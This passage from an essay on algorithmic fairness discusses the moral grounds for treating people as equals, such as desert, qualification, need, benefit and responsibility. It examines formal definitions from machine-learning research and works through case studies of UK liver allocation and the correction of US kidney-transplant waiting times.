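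*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2023) includes a similar variable, the "claim differentiator", which marks people with equal moral claims to a benefit. It is one of four choices, along with how to measure the benefit, which groups to compare, and what pattern the distribution should follow. Some patterns allow people with equal claims to receive unequal benefits, which Aristotle's rule does not. Suppose one policy gives two groups with equal claims an expected benefit of 0.5 each, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.7. The first policy is better under a rule of equality, and the second is better under a rule that maximises the benefit of the worse-off group. The second policy is unfair under t = s(w), even though both groups gain from it.

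### Never favouring a less qualified person

*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) studies a lender that must learn who is creditworthy while lending. In each round, one applicant from each of k populations asks for a loan. The lender sees the applications, chooses one person, and learns only whether that person repays. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem.

A person's merit is the reward the lender can expect from choosing them, such as their probability of repaying. The rule is that, with high probability over the whole process, the lender never favours a less qualified person. If w is merit and t is the chance of being chosen, then for any two applicants in a round

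t₁ > t₂ only if w₁ > w₂

Two people with equal merit must have equal chances. If one has more merit, that person's chance must be at least as high as the other's. Within a round, this is the general definition of fair treatment in *What Is Fairness?*, with two specifications: people with different merit may have equal chances, and more merit may never lead to a lower chance.

A lender that knew everyone's merit could follow the rule by always choosing the best applicant, but it has to learn merit from data. Suppose the data put the repayment rate of population A between 0.80 and 0.90, B between 0.72 and 0.82, and C between 0.65 and 0.74. A and B might be equal, and so might B and C, so the rule requires the lender to give each pair the same chance. A and C must then have the same chance too, although C is certainly worse.

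Joseph and colleagues prove that such caution slows learning. When applicants from the same population are indistinguishable, the number of rounds an unrestricted learner needs before it clearly improves grows in proportion to k, the number of populations, while the number a fair learner needs grows with k³. In some harder problems, where merit depends on an unknown combination of yes-or-no features, the delay caused by fairness grows exponentially with the number of features. These results hold even if the rule requires only that people of equal merit have equal chances, which is the half of Aristotle's rule about equals.

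This complicates the claim by Bothmann and colleagues that good prediction is a precondition of fairness. A lender that must give equal treatment to applicants who might be equals from the first day would take longer to learn to predict well than one that experiments freely, though free experimentation disadvantages the early applicants.

Fleisher objects instead that oppression has affected who has merit, so rewarding merit is likely to reproduce the bias that the field hopes to reduce. Arif Khan and colleagues describe how this can build up over time, citing Bernard Williams's example of a society where any child may compete to become a warrior but only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. The winners of one contest then gain experience that helps them in the next. Joseph and colleagues' rule doesn't account for this, because it takes merit as given in each round. Later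 versions no longer require the lender to know an applicant's group, but according to *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) they still define fairness by one-step rewards.

### Moral judgements behind the formulas

All of these definitions require someone to decide which features matter. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) argues that this decision is a moral one, even when it looks like a technical question about what is relevant to the task. Suppose two applicants have the same exam score, but one took the exam in a second language. A college could call them equal, or conclude that the applicant who used a second language is more able or has worked harder.

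Binns also imagines an admissions panel that believes adversity lowers one group's SAT scores by 100 points, so it treats a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from another. A panel that attributes the gap to personal choices would not make this adjustment. Binns concludes that fairness to individuals and fairness to groups do not conflict in principle, because either kind of measure can express either panel's view. When the measures seem to conflict in practice, people have usually made different, unstated assumptions about the causes of a disparity.

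Fleisher argues that if people must know what fairness requires before they can say who is similar, then defining fairness as similar treatment is circular. The same argument applies to worthiness, but it is a less serious objection there because Bothmann and colleagues say openly that the definition of worthiness is a normative choice. It still means that no one can use their formula to determine the right choice.

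Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common measure. A committee might have one scholarship to give to either a gifted pianist or a gifted mathematician, neither of whom seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slight improvement in one, such as an extra prize, should be enough to decide between them. Often it isn't, which suggests that they were not equal, although neither was worthier.

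Fleisher concludes that no distance can represent similarity in such cases. The problem seems even worse for a single worthiness value, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The rule against favouring the less qualified can avoid this problem, since Ben-David and colleagues state it for a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking. But the rule would then not restrict the choice between the pianist and the mathematician, and the committee would have to choose on other grounds or by lot.

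## Choosing the grounds on which people count as equal

*From fair predictions to just decisions* (2022) gives an example in which a university department uses the same prediction to rank people in opposite orders. The department predicts each researcher's future h-index, a measure of how many papers someone has published and how often others cite them. It interviews the 10% of job applicants with the highest predictions, because they seem to deserve the posts most. It also runs a career support programme for the 10% of its own staff with the lowest predictions, because they need help most. To decide which end of the ranking to favour, the department needs a ground, meaning a reason for counting a feature in someone's favour.

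In *The Idea of Equality* (1962), the philosopher Bernard Williams held that anyone who treats people differently owes them a reason, and that the reason must be relevant to the good being distributed. He thought it a necessary truth that, preventive medicine aside, the proper ground for giving someone medical care is ill health. He called it irrational when a rich patient gets treatment that a poor patient with the same illness cannot afford.

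Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether barbers must then cut hair in order of need. He thought that a barber may work for money or for the conversation, and that a gardener may choose the lawns of people who pay well over those in the worst condition. This seems right about barbers, but a public health service has accepted duties to its patients that a barber has not. Williams's answer is incomplete even for the health service, since a hospital that considers only illness could still put first either the sickest patients or those whom treatment would help most.

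### Desert

Joel Feinberg argued in *Justice and Personal Desert* (1963) that people always deserve things because of some fact about themselves, which he called the basis of their desert. A teacher might have a reason to give a student a high grade if a low one would break his mother's heart, but his mother's feelings cannot make him deserve it because they are not a fact about his work or ability. The basis also depends on what is deserved, so the facts that make someone deserve a prize differ from those that make someone deserve compensation.

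For goods that people produce together, *From fair predictions to just decisions* lists contribution, effort and personal cost as possible bases. These can lead to very different shares. Suppose two colleagues write a 20-page report and share a bonus of 600. One writes 12 pages in 10 hours and the other writes 8 pages in 20 hours. Dividing the bonus by pages gives the first colleague 360 and the second 240, while dividing it by hours gives them 200 and 400.

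People who defend desert say that rewarding it takes a person's actions seriously and encourages useful work. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that nobody deserves their native talents, and that even the willingness to make an effort depends on family and social circumstances. If he is right, a bonus based on hours instead of pages still depends partly on luck.

Desert is also an awkward ground for decisions that rely on predictions. *From fair predictions to just decisions* suggests that the probability of repayment could indicate how much an applicant deserves a loan. But Feinberg required desert to rest on a characteristic the person already has or something the person has already done, and an applicant has not yet repaid or defaulted on the new loan. The bank could point to her past repayments, but then her record would be the basis for desert and the bank would need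 no forecast. It could also say that she is already reliable and that the forecast is evidence of this. If the bank only wants its money back, it may have a good reason for its decision, but that reason has nothing to do with desert.

### Qualification and the critique of merit

An employer who hires the applicant most likely to do the job well is using qualification as the ground, which is different from desert. An applicant who has struggled for years to learn a trade may deserve the job more than a gifted rival and still be worse at it. Aristotle's argument for giving the best flute to the best player is an early defence of qualification. A modern defender could add that the choice affects other people, such as the patients who depend on a newly hired surgeon.

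*Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) connects qualification with formal equality of opportunity, the principle that anyone may apply for a position and that selectors must judge applicants only on relevant attributes. The principle permits a criterion closely related to sex or race if the criterion matters for the job, so it does not guarantee every group some chance of success. More demanding versions of equality of opportunity also require that everyone have a real opportunity to become qualified.

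Iris Marion Young argued in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) that merit lacks the neutrality that is part of its appeal. In her view, it would be neutral only if employers could measure each person's performance without relying on cultural values. Most jobs involve too many different tasks for that, and when people work together, nobody can separate their contributions. Managers also often know little about the work they assess, so they judge character and manner instead. Young concluded that defining qualifications is a political choice, which people should make democratically.

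Amartya Sen made a different objection in *Merit and Justice* (2000). He argued that societies reward actions because they want the results, so what counts as merit depends on what a society wants. For example, a medical school might serve a region where many patients speak a minority language. An applicant's knowledge of that language is irrelevant if the school wants graduates with the highest exam marks, but if it wants to improve the region's health, the language is a qualification, and admitting someone partly because of it is consistent with selecting on merit.

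Neither argument shows that all qualifications are arbitrary. A pilot who cannot land a plane is unqualified in any culture and under almost any aim. The arguments are much more damaging to vague criteria, such as leadership potential, where the assessment depends mostly on the assessor's values.

### Need and expected benefit

A person's need is how far they are from some condition they require. *From fair predictions to just decisions* distinguishes what people need in order to survive, to live a recognisably human life by the standards of their society, and to fulfil their social roles. People have a stronger claim the further they are from the condition, regardless of how they got there. This ground suits those who think the worst off should come first. One objection is that it can direct a scarce good to people who will benefit little from it. Another is that people may take less care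 of what they receive if they expect more help later.

Expected benefit is how much better someone would do with the good (u) than without it (n). Ranking by need puts the lowest n first, while ranking by benefit puts the highest u − n first. In another example from *From fair predictions to just decisions*, an institution has two units of a good, and a unit would improve the outcomes of A, B and C by 2, 3 and 4. Ranking by benefit gives the units to B and C, for a total gain of 7. Giving them to A and C produces a gain of only 6 but leaves the three people's outcomes much closer together, with a Gini index of 0.05 instead of 0.24, where 0 means complete equality.

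The two grounds often coincide, because someone close to death usually has the most to gain from treatment. But a benefit can be negative. As Weerts and colleagues point out, a loan harms a borrower who goes on to default, and a preventive treatment with severe side effects harms a patient who would never have developed the disease. Lending to more people from a poor group therefore does not necessarily benefit them.

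The philosopher John Harris raised a more troubling problem with ranking patients by benefit in *QALYfying the Value of Life* (1987). A person who already has a disability or a second illness may gain fewer healthy years from treatment than someone who is otherwise well, and would then get lower priority because of an earlier misfortune.

### Responsibility

Responsibility usually modifies one of the other grounds. For luck egalitarians, two people with the same need may count as unequal if one took a known risk and the other simply had bad luck.

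Liver transplants are a standard test of this view. Moss and Siegler (1991), in *Should Alcoholics Compete Equally for Liver Transplantation?*, argued that patients whose livers had failed because of alcohol should generally have lower priority. They held these patients responsible for failing to seek treatment, though not for having alcoholism. Cohen and Benjamin (1991) replied in *Alcoholics and Liver Transplantation* that doctors do not examine the moral conduct of other patients, so it would be unfair to examine the conduct of this group alone.

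In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson objects to the ground that luck egalitarians choose. If an uninsured driver carelessly caused a crash and the ambulance crew left him to die, a strict luck egalitarian would see no injustice. Anderson thought no society of equals could accept this.

A hospital can consider behaviour without judging responsibility. According to the British Liver Trust, a charity, the British assessment for a transplant considers whether patients will be able to take their medicines and attend check-ups afterwards. This concerns whether the transplant will work, and someone who has done nothing wrong could still be unable to do these things.

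### Claims and other reasons

John Broome's *Fairness* (1990) distinguishes claims from other reasons for giving someone a good. A person has a claim to a good when it is owed to them. Other reasons include the benefit to everybody else. Broome held that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, which is Aristotle's geometric proportionality applied to claims.

His best-known example concerns a mission so dangerous that whoever goes will probably die. All the candidates are alike except that one has a talent that would make the mission more likely to succeed. Her talent may be a sufficient reason to send her. But she has as strong a claim as anyone else to be spared, so sending her is unfair even if it is right.

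This distinction is a problem for a worthiness measure, w, that includes every reason a decision should depend on. If w includes talent, the candidates are unequal and choosing the talented one is fair by definition, so the formula leaves out what she could complain about. If w measures only the strength of claims, the formula can still represent her complaint, but the commander needs a separate way to decide when success matters more than fairness.

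Broome's rule is also stricter than the condition that treatment rise with worthiness. When a good is indivisible, such as a liver, a ranking gives nothing to a patient with a slightly weaker claim. When claims are equal, Broome favoured a lottery, because a chance of getting the good partly satisfies each claim. His reasoning suggests giving people with unequal claims unequal chances, such as two thirds and one third.

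### Whether equality adds anything once the grounds are fixed

The law professor Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the principle of treating equals equally adds nothing to the choice of grounds on which people count as equal. Applying the principle requires a standard of comparison, which for Westen is a rule about what people with certain features should get. Once we have such a rule, we can apply it to each person separately.

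Suppose a hospital has a rule that everyone with a temperature above 39 degrees gets a bed. If two patients have a temperature of 40, each gets a bed because of their own fever, and nobody has to compare them. Westen concluded that equality has no content without such a rule and adds nothing to one. He also thought that talk of equality did harm by distracting people from the rights actually in dispute.

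Kent Greenawalt replied in *How Empty Is the Idea of Equality?* (1983) that the principle sometimes has force of its own, because the treatment one person receives can be a reason to treat another the same way. This matters most when a rule leaves room for choice. If a law lets a judge set bail anywhere between 1,000 and 2,000 for a certain charge, the judge could set it at 1,000 for one defendant and 2,000 for another whose case is identical. Each decision would be lawful on its own, and only comparing them would show that something is wrong.

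Erwin Chemerinsky's *In Defense of Equality* (1983) offers other reasons to keep the idea of equality. It makes people care about how others are treated, and its rhetorical power helps win rights that people might otherwise lack. It also creates a presumption that people should be treated the same, so anyone who wants to treat them differently has to justify it.

Westen seems right about the main point for the worthiness measure, since once a bank has fixed w and s, equal treatment follows from applying s correctly to each applicant. Greenawalt's point still holds, though, because s allows only one treatment for each level of worthiness. The bail law alone does not meet this requirement, so the judge or judges must settle on one amount for identical cases, even if nothing about the cases favours 1,000 over 1,200.

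Comparison can also reveal a mistake before anyone has agreed on the right rule. If an auditor sends a bank two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and the bank accepts one and refuses the other, the auditor can conclude that at least one decision is wrong without knowing which. Westen could answer that the auditor already relies on a standard by assuming that names are irrelevant, but that standard assumes much less than a complete theory of who deserves a loan.

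Chemerinsky's presumption is less useful here because it puts the burden of justification on someone who wants to add a feature to w, but leaving a feature out also needs a reason. A tax office that ignored how many children a person has would treat a childless person and a parent of five as equals, and the parent could fairly ask for a justification.

### Who gets the next liver

The UK has fewer donor livers than patients who need them, so the ground for choosing between patients affects who dies waiting. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that before 2018, each liver went first to a transplant centre based on the donor's location, and the centre then chose a patient by estimated need.

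A working group began looking for a better system in 2013. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) records that the group's task was to find the method with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. In November 2014 the group recommended ranking patients by benefit, and the National Liver Offering Scheme began to do so in March 2018.

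The British Liver Trust describes two alternatives to benefit. Ranking by need would put the sickest patients first. It is easy to understand, and most countries do something like it, but the sickest patients may not survive as long after the operation. Ranking by utility would give priority to those who would live longest with the new liver, so the sickest patients would be more likely to die waiting. Benefit is meant to combine the two, but it is the hardest to check because nobody can observe how long the same patient would have lived both with a transplant and without one.

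The scheme's Transplant Benefit Score relies on two statistical models that Allen and colleagues built from national records. One predicts survival on the waiting list and the other survival after a transplant. The inputs include the patient's recent test results and facts about the donor, such as age and blood group, so a patient's score changes from one liver to the next. A computer subtracts the first prediction from the second, and the liver goes first to the patient with the largest difference.

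The score only counts days of life within the next five years. This limit can reverse the order of two patients, as in this invented example:

| Patient | Years without a transplant | Years with a transplant | Lifetime gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3 | 30 | 27 | 2 |
| Aged 65 | 1 | 12 | 11 | 4 |

The younger patient would gain 16 more years than the older one over a lifetime, but the older patient would benefit twice as much within five years. Counting only those five years excludes the 25 years the younger patient would live afterwards.

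Researchers found a similar pattern when they modelled the benefit score using synthetic data and the records of 1,808 patients from the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh. Patients aged 60 or over and patients aged 25 to 49 had the same median liver disease severity, 56 on the UK's standard score. Yet the median benefit score was 1,317 for the older group and 706 for the younger. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer with a severity below 49, the minimum for joining the waiting list, while many younger patients needed a severity above 60. American and Eurotransplant rules did not favour either age group.

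Almost all of this gap comes from the prediction of survival without a transplant. The median prediction was 263 days for older patients and 861 for younger patients, a difference of 598 days. With a transplant, the figures were 1,599 and 1,573 days, out of about 1,826 in five years. The score nominally measures benefit, but between these two groups it measures almost entirely need, defined as the risk of dying soon.

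The scheme's defenders can also point to its first two years, when deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplants did not get worse. Death rates on the list also became more equal across ages as livers moved from younger to older patients. The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that between 6 and 12 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10 to 11 per cent before the scheme. These years include the pandemic, when the scheme paused and some centres closed, so it is hard to attribute the changes to the score.

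Whether the scheme is unfair to younger patients therefore depends on who counts as equal. Younger patients have a strong complaint if equals are people with the same severity of disease, but a weaker one if equals are people with the same risk of dying without a transplant and the predictions are right. But the predictions may be wrong, because the data cover each patient for only a limited time and the waiting-list records may be biased.

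People have also made choices about the score that statistical modelling could not settle. In May 2023, after discussion in two committees, the scheme stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, although this factor was statistically significant in the models for patients without cancer. The scheme also has a separate path for people with certain rarer conditions and ranks them by waiting time, which it ignores for most other patients. A random draw sends about a tenth of the livers at this stage to that path. This resembles Broome's use of chance, although here the lottery is between groups ranked on different grounds.

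In April 2025, charities called for peer review of the calculation, a review of how it weights age, and the inclusion of quality of life, in PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025). PSC is primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors typically diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties. PSC Support's *NLOS*, its September response to a draft of the official review, describes patients who felt they were "just existing" on the list. According to this response, the draft recommended a score based on need that includes measures of quality of life as well as the risk of death. The draft also recommended a simpler score that patients could calculate themselves and a way to appeal, and it advised against using age as an unadjusted variable.

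Ranking patients by need instead of benefit would not by itself help younger patients. Older patients would still rank higher if need still meant the risk of dying soon and age still raised the predicted risk. Considering quality of life could change the order, since a person can be exhausted for years without being close to death. But PSC Support agrees with the draft that nobody yet has a validated way to measure quality of life for this purpose.

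Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that work to implement it would begin. The benefit score was still in use in July 2026, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

### When the norm itself is discriminatory

Everyone in the dispute over livers defends a ground that a hospital could reasonably choose. The grounds were less reasonable in Seattle in the early 1960s, when a committee of local citizens chose which patients with kidney failure would get the few places for dialysis. *Life* magazine reported in 1962 that the members considered sex, marital status, income, education and occupation, among other things. They were trying to judge each patient's worth to the community.

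A computer could probably have learned this standard and applied it more consistently than the committee did. Two patients with the same social standing would then always have received the same treatment, but a poor patient without a family would still have lost to a prosperous married one. Bothmann and colleagues acknowledge, as a limit of their framework, that no technique for training or correcting a model can make the decisions fair if the norm that defines worthiness is discriminatory.

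## Observable features: which recorded facts may justify a difference

A norm that nobody considers discriminatory can still rely on facts that discrimination has shaped, such as the low income of a woman whose employers have underpaid her. A bank has a good reason to look at income, since borrowers repay loans out of it, so someone has to decide whether the bank may count her lower income against her.

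### Recorded values and corrected values

In its basic framework, *What Is Fairness?* uses observable features as recorded, even when protected attributes are present. Only the unobservable feature z gets a correction. Its recorded or predicted value gives way to z′, the value it would have in a "fictitious, normatively desired" (FiND) world, where protected attributes have no causal effect on the outcome. Worthiness is then

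w = f(v, z′)

An appendix to the paper takes up the case in which gender has affected income, which is an observable feature. The proposed extension replaces v as well:

w = f(v′, z′)

Suppose a woman earns 40,000 and would have earned 46,000 if sex had no effect on pay. The 40,000 is observable from her payslips, but no document shows the 46,000, so someone has to estimate it with a causal model. A tax office that needed no predictions when it used actual income would need a model of the labour market to use the estimate.

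The correction doesn't always help the person it concerns. With a 20 per cent tax on income above 10,000, the woman would owe 7,200 instead of 6,000, so she would pay tax on money that discrimination had kept from her. A bank that used the higher figure would probably treat her better, although she would still have to repay the loan out of her actual income of 40,000.

Some features are also terms of the transaction. In an example based on German credit records, Bothmann and colleagues correct women's savings, credit risk and requested loan amounts. Suppose a woman asks for 9,000 and the model estimates that she would have asked for 11,000 if sex had no effect. The permitted-risk rule is stricter for loans above 10,000, so the bank would accept only half as much risk from her, even though she would owe only 9,000. This seems a good reason to leave the amount as recorded, at least in the part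 of f that sets the risk limit.

*Privilege Scores* (2025) makes no such exception. It corrects every feature that a protected attribute influences, and it also corrects the outcome in the training data.

### Gaps that a legitimate feature explains

Another approach leaves the records alone and asks which features may produce a gap between groups. Its simplest form is conditional statistical parity. Someone names a set of legitimate features L, and among people with the same value of L, every group must have the same rate of acceptance:

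P(yes | L = l, G = g) = P(yes | L = l, G = g′)

for all groups g and g′ and every value l. Suppose a city is hiring bus drivers and considers only a licence for heavy vehicles legitimate. It hires half of the applicants who have one and trains a tenth of those who don't.

| Applicants | With a licence | Of these, hired | Without a licence | Of these, hired | Total hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
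| 100 women | 40 | 20 | 60 | 6 | 26 |
| 100 men | 70 | 35 | 30 | 3 | 38 |

The city hires 26 per cent of the women and 38 per cent of the men, which violates ordinary statistical parity. Its hiring still satisfies conditional statistical parity, because the difference in how many women and men hold the licence explains the whole gap.

This requirement is weaker than treating equals equally. Like Loi and colleagues' condition, it compares only group averages, so the city could pick 20 of the 40 licensed women and 35 of the 70 licensed men by their birthdays and still meet it.

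The result also depends heavily on what goes into L. If the city counted ten years of full-time driving as legitimate, it could justify a larger gap, including any part that arose because bus companies used to turn women away. A long list also causes a statistical problem, since few applicants will match on every feature. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that when demographic groups are small, standard fairness measures often flag violations that are essentially noise, and proposes tests that adapt to the size of the group. Tests on groups of applicants who match on many features are likely to need a similar adjustment.

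### Feature exemptions

Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, divide features into critical ones, which are allowed to create a gap between groups, and general ones, which are not. For a firefighter, the ability to lift heavy weights is critical because the job includes carrying people out of burning buildings. An employer may still use general features, such as reference letters, as long as they add no disparity. General features can help the employer choose among applicants when, for example, 60 per cent pass a test and only 10 per cent can be interviewed.

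American law contains exemptions of this kind. The Equal Pay Act allows employers to pay men and women differently if merit or seniority explains the difference. Employers can also defend a practice that disadvantages a protected group by showing that it is a business necessity. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court rejected this defence for certain aptitude tests because they had too little to do with the jobs.

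Dutta and colleagues show that an auditor who checks conditional statistical parity with the critical features as L can miss real disparities. Suppose a firm shows a job advertisement to men whose coding skills are above some threshold and to women whose skills are below it. If half of each group is above the threshold, equal shares of men and women see the advertisement, but no skilled woman sees it. The auditor will find the problem only by conditioning on coding skill.

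Conditioning can also make a fair decision look discriminatory. Suppose half of the women and half of the men applying for a job have a certain skill. A test gives one point for the skill, and every man scores an extra point because only men received coaching. The employer knows who was coached, subtracts the extra point, and hires everyone who has the skill. Sex then has no influence on who gets the job. But a woman with a score of 1 has the skill and a man with a score of 1 does not, so among applicants with that score the employer hires every woman and no man. Conditional statistical parity, with the test score as the legitimate feature, would count this as extreme discrimination against men, even though the difference arises only because the employer corrected the scores for coaching.

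Dutta and colleagues therefore list six conditions for a measure of non-exempt disparity, meaning disparity that the critical features do not account for:

1. It is zero if the protected attribute has no causal influence on the decision.
2. It is above zero if the decision reveals something about the protected attribute that the critical features do not.
3. It detects hidden disparities like the one in the advertisement.
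4. It equals the total disparity if no feature is critical.
5. It never rises when someone reclassifies a general feature as critical.
6. It is zero if every feature is critical.

They prove that no measure calculated from recorded data alone can meet all six, because two different causal histories can produce the same records even when only one involves discrimination. Their proposed measure meets all six, but it requires the true causal model. The usual measure of violations of conditional statistical parity fully meets only the second and sixth.

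The sixth condition gives a lot of power to whoever decides which features are critical, since an employer who gets all of them accepted as critical has no disparity left to explain. Dutta and colleagues assume the critical features are already known and acknowledge that identifying them may require ethical judgement. The court in *Griggs* had to make that judgement about the aptitude tests.

### Business necessity in a causal model

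Researchers using causal diagrams can express the same idea with a business necessity set, which lists the variables through which a protected attribute may legitimately relate to the outcome. They divide the gap between two groups into a direct effect of the attribute, indirect effects through features it influences, and associations it does not cause. They then require that every part not covered by the set be zero.

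Suppose a bank approves women 12 percentage points less often than men. In a simple additive model, 2 points might be a direct effect of gender, 7 might come from occupation and 3 from credit history. If only occupation may justify a difference, the bank has to remove 5 points. If credit history may justify one too, the bank has to remove only the 2-point direct effect. If no feature may, it has to remove all 12 points.

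Dutta and colleagues object that some disparities cannot be attributed to any single causal path. For example, each applicant's file might contain two digits. The first is 0 or 1 at random, and the second is the same as the first for women and different for men. Neither digit alone reveals anything about sex, but together they reveal it completely. If the first digit counts as critical, a method that follows causal paths may exempt any disparity a model produces from the pair. Dutta and colleagues count that disparity as non-exempt because the second digit, a general feature, also contributed to it.

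### Whether every effect of a protected attribute must go

The FiND world has no exempt features, so every effect of a protected attribute must be removed, whichever causal path it takes. The abstract of the 2025 version of *What Is Fairness?* still describes a world in which protected attributes "have no causal effects" and mentions no admissible paths.

This is almost the same as having an empty business necessity set, except that the FiND world keeps associations that the attribute did not cause. If the women who apply for loans happen to be younger than the men, and the bank lends less to young people, some of the gap between women and men can remain.

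Bothmann and colleagues defend the strict view on legal grounds. Many laws forbid discrimination based on a protected attribute, and they conclude from this that the path is irrelevant. The argument is doubtful because the path often matters in law. The Equal Pay Act, for example, makes exceptions for merit and seniority, and European Union law lets an employer justify a rule that indirectly disadvantages one sex if the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

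The strict view also has trouble with hiring firefighters. Sex affects how much people can lift, and not only because of discrimination. If an applicant can lift 40 kilograms and the model estimates that she could lift 60 in the FiND world, the fire service would be hiring her for strength she doesn't have. Bothmann and colleagues could reply that society need not treat sex as a protected attribute for this task. But then nothing in the formula would stop the fire service from rejecting women out of prejudice. An exemption for lifting avoids both problems.

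A better argument for the strict view is that legitimate features can preserve old injustices. If a firm refused to hire women until ten years ago, none of its female employees has more than ten years of seniority. A pay scale based on seniority then still pays women less because of a policy the firm has abandoned. An exemption for seniority would permit this, whereas using the FiND world as the standard would not.

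A single feature can also reflect both fair and unfair effects. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, gives the example of a Black high school student with a grade average of 3.7 who applies for something and gets no callback. To judge whether this was fair, we might compare him with a white student. But race may have affected his grades both in a way we consider fair, through what he knows, and in a way we consider unfair. If the unfair effect lowered his average by 0.2 points, the right comparison is a white student with 3.9. Classifying grades as entirely "critical" or entirely "general" would not separate the two effects.

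Methods based on path-specific effects try to separate the two. According to an essay in Phenomenal World (2019), they change a person's race in a causal diagram and trace the consequences, keeping only the effects that travel along paths someone has judged fair. The Alan Turing Institute's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* warns that a faulty diagram may lead an auditor to certify an unfair model, and that nothing in the method would reveal the mistake. Even with a correct diagram, unrecorded common causes can make it impossible to calculate the effect along one path, so the auditor gets only a range. For the student, that range might include both 3.7 and 3.9.

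### Comparing what each feature contributes

Other researchers look at how a model arrives at its predictions. Ferrara describes the Equal Treatment Inspector, which grew out of joint research first published in 2023. It uses Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. For example, an applicant's score might be 10 points above average because savings added 15 and a short employment history subtracted 5. A second model then predicts each person's protected attribute from these contributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the first model treats the groups differently.

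Examining how much each feature contributes to a person's score can detect biases that cancel out in the total. If savings add 5 points for women and subtract 5 for men, while employment history does the reverse, both groups have the same average score, but the contributions still reveal each person's sex.

But the test does not allow legitimate differences. A prediction is the sum of its contributions and a constant, so if the contributions contain no information about sex, neither do the predictions. Passing the test therefore implies statistical parity. A model that scored the city's bus drivers by licence alone would fail, because someone who guessed "man" for every applicant whose licence raised the score and "woman" for the rest would be right about 70 men and 60 women, or 65 per cent of the time.

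CONDOR, another method in Ferrara's thesis, does allow for legitimate features. It is meant for auditors who can see a ranking and the applicants' features but not the formula used to rank them. It estimates how much of the ranking and how much of the protected attribute the legitimate features can explain, then tests whether the unexplained parts are related. A ranking based on the licence alone would pass, but as with conditional statistical parity, someone must first decide that the licence is legitimate.

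### Waiting time for a kidney

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets US transplant rules, has corrected an observable feature for thousands of people. Patients who need a kidney move up the list the longer they wait. An adult on the list can start to accumulate waiting time once they begin dialysis or their estimated kidney function is 20 millilitres of blood filtered per minute or less.

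Laboratories estimate kidney function from a blood test, and for years the common formulas also used race. One formula multiplied the estimate by about 1.16 for Black patients. If a white patient and a Black patient of the same age and sex had identical blood tests, the white patient might have an estimate of 18 and qualify, while the Black patient would have 20.9 and not qualify.

In 2022 the network banned formulas that include race. Another rule took effect in January 2023 and gave hospitals a year to look for Black patients on their lists whom the old formulas had delayed. If old records show that a patient would have qualified earlier under a race-neutral formula, the hospital applies for a correction and the patient's waiting time starts from the earlier date. The Associated Press reported that by mid-March 2024 more than 14,300 Black patients had received corrections, which gave them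 credit for two more years of waiting on average. More than 2,800 of them had since received a transplant, although some would have received one anyway.

The correction needs much less guesswork than estimating someone's income in the FiND world, because the hospital has the old blood test and only has to recalculate the result. But a patient who rarely saw a doctor may have no old test, so the people with the worst access to care could be the least likely to benefit. The rule also addresses only one way race can affect waiting time. It does nothing about the higher rates of kidney disease among Black Americans, for example, which the strict view might require the network to consider.

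The rule does more than remove the multiplier, because a Black patient's corrected date can be earlier than the day the patient joined the list. A white patient who was not on dialysis gets no credit for the time before joining. A white patient who joined two years late could object that a Black patient who joined just as late is their equal. The network's defenders can answer that the old formula made Black patients look healthier and so may have delayed their referral, which it could not have done to white patients. This is true of Black patients as a group, but some of those who received the credit would have joined late under any formula.

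Dropping race did not make the estimates equally accurate for everyone either. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the main replacement formula, reported in 2021 that the old formula overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimates it by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimates it by 3.9 in others. These figures cover people with a wide range of kidney function, so the errors near 20 may be smaller. Still, if equals are people with the same true kidney function, the new formula also treats them unequally. It is easier to defend if equals are people of the same age and sex with the same blood test result.

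### Features that people can change

A loan applicant can choose how much to ask for, whereas a patient cannot alter an old blood test. If a bank accepts more risk on loans up to 10,000, someone who wants 15,000 could ask two banks for 7,500 each. Both banks would record a small loan, and neither would know about the total debt. Computer scientists call the study of such behaviour strategic classification.

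A bank can welcome an applicant's decision to pay off a credit card, because it improves her record and also makes her a safer borrower. Coaching for a test, however, may raise the score without improving the skill. If a course costs 1,000 and adds 5 points, an employer might respond by raising the pass mark by 5, and skilled applicants who cannot afford the course could then fail a test they would have passed before.

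## Unobservable features: hidden traits and their proxies

The employer whose applicants can pay for coaching wants to hire for a skill but sees only a test score. Unlike the repayment of a new loan, the skill already exists, but nobody can observe it directly. Nor can anyone directly observe need, ability or perseverance. To include such a trait in a worthiness measure, a decision-maker has to use a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. The proxy may be less accurate for some people than for others.

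### Three spaces

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes a decision using three "spaces", each a set of points with a distance between any two.

- The construct space contains people's true traits, such as the grit a college hopes to find in its applicants.
- The observed space contains what someone has recorded, such as answers to a questionnaire in which applicants rate their own grit.
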